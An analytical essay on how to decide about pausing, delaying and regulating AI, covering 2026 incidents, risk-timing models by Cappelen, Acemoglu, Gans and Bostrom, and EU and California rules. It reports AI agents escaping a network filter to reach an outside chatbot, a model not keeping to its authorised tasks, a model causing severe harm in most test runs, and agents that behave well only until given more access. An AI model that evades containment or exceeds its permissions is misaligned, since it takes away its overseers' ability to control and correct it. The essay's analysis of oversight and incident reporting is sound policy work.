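The companies reacted to the attack and to Anthropic's break-ins. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported a week later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

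The companies delayed products, which costs them money and customers. That is a stronger response than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2025 had met earlier warning signs. But the companies themselves decided when to stop and restart. The agent reached the chatbot about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the changes OpenAI had made by then had not closed every route to the internet.

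Promises about future pauses had meanwhile weakened. Semafor reported in February, before the summer's disclosures, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. President Trump, who also signed, vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. In November Christiano was still saying publicly that OpenAI wasn't doing enough.

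Outside scrutiny has improved in at least one case. METR and Redwood's investigators had six days at OpenAI, whereas Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic has also added the situations it was unprepared for to its pre-release tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to interpret a warning according to what they already wanted to do. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. They point out that after COVID-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts couldn't rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. The events of 2026 fit this expectation fairly well, because a president who opposed slowing AI before the September incident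 still opposed it afterwards.

Their own example of air safety, however, shows that people can learn reliably from failures when they have built institutions for the purpose. Investigators examine every crash in great detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. The AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting harm, so it's also hard to predict from them how governments would respond to an AI accident that killed thousands.

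### When delaying a failure makes it worse

Safety work might itself remove the small failures that people could learn from. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. With it she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so you shouldn't give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

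- A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting an event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

Suppose the first failure would come in three years and kill 20,000 people. With a new safeguard it would come in six years and kill 2 million. Now relax the first premise, and give the safeguard a 90 per cent chance of preventing the failure altogether. The expected number of deaths with the safeguard is still

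0.1 × 2,000,000 = 200,000

which is ten times as many as without it.

But this calculation counts only the first failure. If people kept developing AI after 20,000 deaths, the larger failure might still happen three years later, bringing the total without the safeguard to 2,020,000 deaths. Unlike a climber who is back on the ground after a fall, AI keeps its abilities after one system causes a disaster. The early failure saves lives only if it makes people stop or become much more careful.

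Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You obviously should, even though the first attack will then be on the larger town. Cappelen and colleagues reply that later AI disasters are not certain, as the later attacks are, and that an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent them. But in response to other critics, who say that people could learn from failures, they argue that fallible people and institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. The two replies are in tension, because the case for an early failure depends heavily on people learning from it.

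Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while causing damage requires very little. Even if AI made safeguards and dangers grow equally fast, the dangers would sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect a serious failure eventually if AI keeps getting more powerful without limit, but weaker reasons to think one is certain at whatever level people might choose to stop.

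The third premise fails for some of the most prominent proposals. A commenter on LessWrong points out that Yudkowsky's main safety proposal is a halt, which would keep the climber from going any higher. Other measures soften the fall, which weakens the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that these measures would prevent a final disaster. They accept, however, that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea because the climber could grab them as she fell, even though they would also help her climb higher. The medicine company's offline copies would also soften a fall, unless they made the managers feel so safe that they gave the agent much more access.

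The argument works best against measures that hide small failures while AI becomes more powerful, such as retraining a model against a single test. Even there, people can learn without letting a disaster happen. Researchers can provoke failures in sealed simulations, and companies can publish their near misses.

### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the faults of the next generation of models from what researchers know about the current one, using past generations as practice. People could already make such forecasts themselves. Before training a new model, a developer would predict how often it will break a rule in each of fifty situations, how often it will recognise that it is being tested, and which new faults will appear. The developer would give these predictions to an outside body, which would add some situations the developer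 had never seen.

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between it and the result, so a lower score means a smaller error. If a forecaster had looked at the Opus models and predicted that Mythos 5 would do severe harm in 35 per cent of runs, the score would have been (0.82 − 0.35)² ≈ 0.22, since the actual rate was 82 per cent. Someone who knew nothing and guessed 50 per cent would have scored better, at about 0.10.

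To test a remedy, the developer would finalize the method on the old model and then apply it unchanged to the new one. Christiano's confidence in learning from experiments would have much better support if forecasts and remedies held up even across large jumps in ability, as would Yudkowsky's fears if they failed whenever models gained a new ability or kind of access. Nobody could check a forecast about a system that had already overpowered them, but a long record of forecasts would show how quickly predictions get worse as the gap between models grows.

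Companies could also publish in advance which test results would make them stop training and for how long. Outsiders could then compare those promises with what the companies did when the results came in.

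## How irreversibility should change decisions about AI

A company that promises to stop training after a bad test result still has to decide how long to stop. The answer depends on what it might destroy by continuing and what it would learn by waiting. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in 1974, in work on the natural environment.

### The worth of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, and Claude Henry independently analysed the same kind of decision. If people expect to learn more about what a forest is worth, leaving it standing has an extra benefit, because they can still cut it down later. Economists call this benefit option value. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages miss this benefit, and so choose the irreversible action too often.

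Suppose people could use a new technology for two periods, and it yields 10 in each period if it is safe. There is a 0.1 chance that it is harmful, and then using it causes a permanent loss of 150. Deploying it now is worth, on average,

(0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 150) = 3

If people wait one period and learn which case holds, they give up the first period's gain of 10 but deploy only if the technology is safe. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Deploying now is better than never deploying, but worse than waiting.

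Deploying now becomes the better choice if people can limit the harm. If they could stop the loss at 30, deploying now would be worth 18 − 3 = 15, and waiting would still be worth 9. Deploying now is also better if they would learn nothing by waiting. They would then face the same gamble a period later with half the benefits left, worth 9 − 15 = −6, so they would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. So a permanent loss justifies a delay only if people can learn something that could change their decision.

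Most tests teach something but not everything. Suppose a period of testing catches a share s of harmful technologies and never rejects a safe one. Waiting and then deploying whatever passes is worth

9 − 15 × (1 − s)

which is more than 3 only if s is above 0.6. A developer that spends a pause running tests its models can recognise may not reach that figure. The standard also rises with the size of the loss. If the permanent loss were 1,500, deploying now would be worth −132, and people should never deploy without a test that catches more than 94 per cent of harmful technologies.

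### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once

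yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where

- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming
- λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is coming
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

In the worked example, these three factors start at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.005. A sector should therefore switch only when its yearly gain is more than 0.5 per cent of what it would lose by getting stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent, so more sectors can switch. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

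A better technology can call for slower adoption because faster growth makes the possible damage grow faster too, and when benefits keep growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small part of their total value. By the model's formula, a sector of the most harmful kind that got stuck at the start would lose about 336 times its initial yearly output at the lower growth rate, and about 2,050 times at the higher one. The difference is so large because the example discounts the future by 4 per cent a year, and growth of 3.8 per cent almost cancels that. The 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate the reasoning and are not a timetable. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption.

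Companies left to themselves would switch to AI too early, because other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which less dangerous sectors choose freely and the others must wait until a set date.

In this model, people learn simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers what happens if people learn about harm only by using AI. In that case, if AI is used half as widely, the chance of discovering a harm is also halved.

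Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, and causes damage of 50 per period if AI is harmful, which has a probability of 0.22. Full use then loses 1 on average in the first period, since 10 − (0.22 × 50) = −1. Over two periods, without discounting, the choices compare as follows:

- Full use that people can reverse is worth 6.8. They lose 1 at first but find out for certain, and carry on only if AI is safe.
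- Full use that they can't reverse is worth −2, because they lose 1 on average in both periods.
- Half use that they can't reverse is worth 0.7. It sometimes reveals the harm while only half the economy is stuck with it.
- No use is worth 0.

A mild pessimist should adopt AI quickly if the decision is reversible, and might try it on a small scale even if the decision is irreversible. An optimist facing an irreversible decision should slow down, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Gans adds that laboratories tend to measure direct effects and may miss how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but still change how millions of people behave.

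The two models suit different harms. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which resemble the problems the internet caused. A school can learn from a bad year with AI tutors, but no one would survive extinction to learn from it. A small trial would also reveal little about an agent that behaves well only until it has more access. The assumption in both models that no news is good news has a similar weakness, because a year without problems from one system may not be good evidence about a much more capable successor.

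They also agree on more than their main conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might help people learn, and Gans wants governments to prepare ways of limiting harm. He also recommends funding several AI designs, so that people have another to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful.

In other work for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This is plausible when a company can afford to pay for the harm. But liability fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it can't deter anyone from causing a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it.

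### Precaution, and the risks of delay

Governments adopted a version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe.

The case for precaution about AI is that launching a dangerous system is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. If people wait ten years for a system that turns out to be safe, they lose ten years of its benefits, but if they launch one that kills everyone, they lose everything they might have done afterwards.

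The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including delay, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who holds back a new drug until its safety is certain may let patients die whom the drug would have saved, and those deaths are as permanent as any the drug might have caused. Sunstein still thought it was worth giving something up to keep options open, provided that people counted the irreversible losses of both acting and delaying.

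The most obvious irreversible harm from delaying AI is the deaths that better medicine might have prevented. Delay could also let a less careful company take the lead. If a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one and pauses for six months, the careless company may launch first, in which case the pause will have made the outcome worse. This second objection applies to a company that pauses alone, and is much weaker against a pause that binds every developer.

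A pause could also entrench power. Somebody has to enforce it, and a government that stopped private research but exempted its own army might gain an advantage nobody else could ever overcome. A ban on new models could protect the companies that already have the best ones.

Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in badly designed rules, while those that wait too long may lose the chance to act. They argue that anyone who believes AI could transform society has an overwhelmingly strong reason to keep as many options open as possible. Building expertise and emergency plans now keeps options open at modest cost. But some options are dangerous to hold. The power to shut down any data centre at short notice would be very useful for stopping a rogue system, but also for silencing a government's opponents.

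### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom, who warned in 2002 that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe, makes the most forceful argument about the harm of delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

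He starts by supposing that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. People may also value the years they already expect more highly than extra centuries. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and his estimates of the best delay get longer when he allows for this.

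The 97 per cent figure also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, a delay is often worthwhile. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable of general human-level work, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests are available, he recommends working until the results are good enough to launch, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

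This plan depends on people being able to pause when competition would be fiercest, and it assumes they can safely study the finished system. Yudkowsky would say that by then they have already begun their only attempt. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The choice of whom to count matters even more. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now. He cites a 2021 model by Binder in which people should delay a launch as long as another year's work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of waiting. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is 20 per cent today and halves every five years. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so by this rule they should wait roughly two years and accept a 15 per cent risk. Someone with the same view of the technology who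 cares only about the survival of humanity, and puts the other risks of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year, should wait about 24 years, until the risk is below 1 per cent.

The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the caveat that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. One commenter on the post accepts that many people want their children to be happy, which favours waiting longer, but points out that people also want their parents to be happy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

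*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is worrying if a few people make the decision, because an elderly leader could have good personal reasons to take a risk that most young people would refuse.

### Speed and reversibility in the law

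The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already includes some of these ideas. Companies can voluntarily follow this code for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on systemic risks from the most advanced models lists six characteristics that can contribute to such a risk. One is speed, where a risk is "potentially outpacing mitigations". Another is being difficult or impossible to reverse, which covers both permanent changes and those that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

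The Code also gives companies less time to report some incidents than others. Once a company knows that its model was involved, it normally has

- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's copying its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

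Two days is quick, but people may need longer to find out whether the disruption is irreversible. The count also starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. If the five-day rule had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's five days would have started about nine days after the first break-in.

The opening principles reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* include the precautionary principle. In practice, this means companies should consider current trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. They must also assess a model fully before putting it on the European market, and do lighter checks at chosen points, such as when they give it to more users or connect it to new tools. These are sensible times to check because both changes increase how much a failure could affect.

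California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk by size. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that the harm must involve more than 50 people or more than 1 billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers far smaller harms than the collapse of a society, but its definition leaves out speed and reversibility. A gradual loss of human influence would probably fall outside it because there would be no single incident.

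Stix and colleagues note that SB 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. According to *AISN 63*, an AI safety newsletter, these reports should let governments step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and its attorney general's suspicions. All three usually take time, which is a serious weakness in a rule about fast harms.

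### Permissions, release, recovery and approval

People who think catastrophe can happen without ill intent have the strongest reason to limit what AI systems can do without approval. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether a task needs a particular tool, and then giving the system only the permissions the task requires.

Human approval works best when few actions require it. Suppose the medicine company's agent proposes 1,000 deletions a month and a manager has an hour to review them. That gives her 3.6 seconds for each, barely enough to read the file name. If only 20 of the deletions involve records with no copy beyond the agent's reach, and she reviews only those, she has three minutes for each. Someone other than the agent has to identify those 20. The company could also hold every deletion for a month before carrying it out, so that fewer would be irreversible.

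For people who think the worst outcomes would have to be deliberate, the most important decision is who gets access to the model. A developer can offer a dangerous capability to vetted customers, monitor how they use it, and widen access later. It should publish the weights last, if at all, since it can't recall them.

Staged release also suits people who expect to correct mistakes, provided that each stage is large enough to reveal them. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, while a trial of 30,000 has about a 95 per cent chance.

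A tested recovery plan can be worth as much as waiting. In the example with a permanent loss of 150, a plan that reliably limited the loss to 30 would raise the value of deploying now from 3 to 15. Waiting was worth 9, so deploying now with the plan would be better if the plan cost less than 6. If the plan worked only half the time, deploying now would be worth 9 before subtracting the plan's cost, so waiting would be better. A company that has never rehearsed its recovery doesn't know how reliable its plan is, so it can't tell which choice is better.

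None of this satisfies people who think there is only one attempt, because they don't expect anyone to recover from a failure in a system above the dangerous level. They see building such a system as the irreversible action that needs approval, and they think a company shouldn't be able to approve its own. They would also want the pauses of 2026 to last until researchers had learned something that justified continuing, however long that took.

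People who fear a slow loss of control would pay to keep the ability to reverse it. If the city's housing office had kept 100 caseworkers instead of 40, each could have trained three more, and the office would have had all 400 in nine months instead of 18. The extra 60 salaries would cost 3 million dollars a year. The city might never need the extra caseworkers, and the finance director would be tempted to cut their jobs every year that the system worked well.
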